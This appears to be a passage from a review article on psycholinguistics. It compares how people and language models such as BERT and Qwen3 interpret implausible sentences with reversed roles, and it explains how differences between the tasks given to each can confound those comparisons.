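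Turning a score into a choice also hides small effects. If general knowledge changes a model's preference from strong to moderate, the choice stays the same and the measured shift is zero. Karakaş reports the underlying scores only for Qwen3, whose preference for the second noun was stronger, by about 5.74, when plausibility favoured the first. This difference is in natural logarithms averaged over tokens, so it means a factor of about 300 per token. An effect this large is hard to attribute to a subtle difference in who is more likely to run from reporters. Something in the continuations, such as rare words, may have contributed.

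Karakaş cites multilingual tests from 2025 in which models often attached a clause to the nearest noun regardless of language, though the results depended strongly on the prompt format. Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes miss plausibility cues that people use, depending on the model and the setup. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people respond similarly to reversed roles in English, Mandarin and German, while the surprisal of language models follows a different trend in each language.

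### Differences of task and differences of mechanism

The three direct comparisons all gave people and models different tasks, so differences between their results could come from the tasks.

| Comparison | What people did | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | read sentences while researchers recorded brain responses | gave each verb a probability |
| Asami and Sugawara | answered a question after the sentence had disappeared | judged two sentences, both in the input, after fine-tuning |
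| Karakaş | answered a "who" question under time pressure | gave probabilities to two continuations |

People and BERT can show similar drops in accuracy for different reasons, and memory is the clearest example. Both became less accurate as Asami and Sugawara added clauses, with BERT falling from 74.1% to 65.1%. People had to remember the sentence, so they could have forgotten who did what. BERT had the whole text in its input when it answered, so it may have confused the participants of different clauses, but it can't have forgotten them as a person does.

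The way a question is presented can also create or remove an effect. In the noisy-channel experiments, people saw the sentence and the question together, and implausibility had a large effect when one change would repair the sentence. In the study by Asami and Sugawara, the sentence disappeared before the question appeared, and implausibility had almost no effect. If two groups of people can differ this much because of the procedure, a difference of similar size between people and models is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms.

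Contrasts within one model are better evidence when the task stays the same. BERT's accuracy, for example, fell from 83.3% on active sentences to 7.0% on sentences whose verbs have three participants. People also found three participants harder, but they still answered correctly about two-thirds of the time. Fine-tuning had taught BERT to use word order in one construction but not in others.

The noisy-channel experiments suggest a fairer test, because they measure how much a change in the surrounding text shifts the interpretation of the same sentence. An experimenter could give a model a passage with many missing words and then ask who received what in "The mother gave the candle the daughter". In people, adding errors to the other sentences lowered literal readings from 56.1% to 42.7%. A model that allows for errors in the same way should also shift towards the sensible reading, and more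 for a dropped word than for an added one. The shifts can be compared even if the model starts from a different level, unless that level is close to 0% or 100%. The three comparisons varied the sentences but not the amount of noise around them, so they can't show whether a model that prefers the sensible reading is correcting a likely error or only following its stored knowledge.
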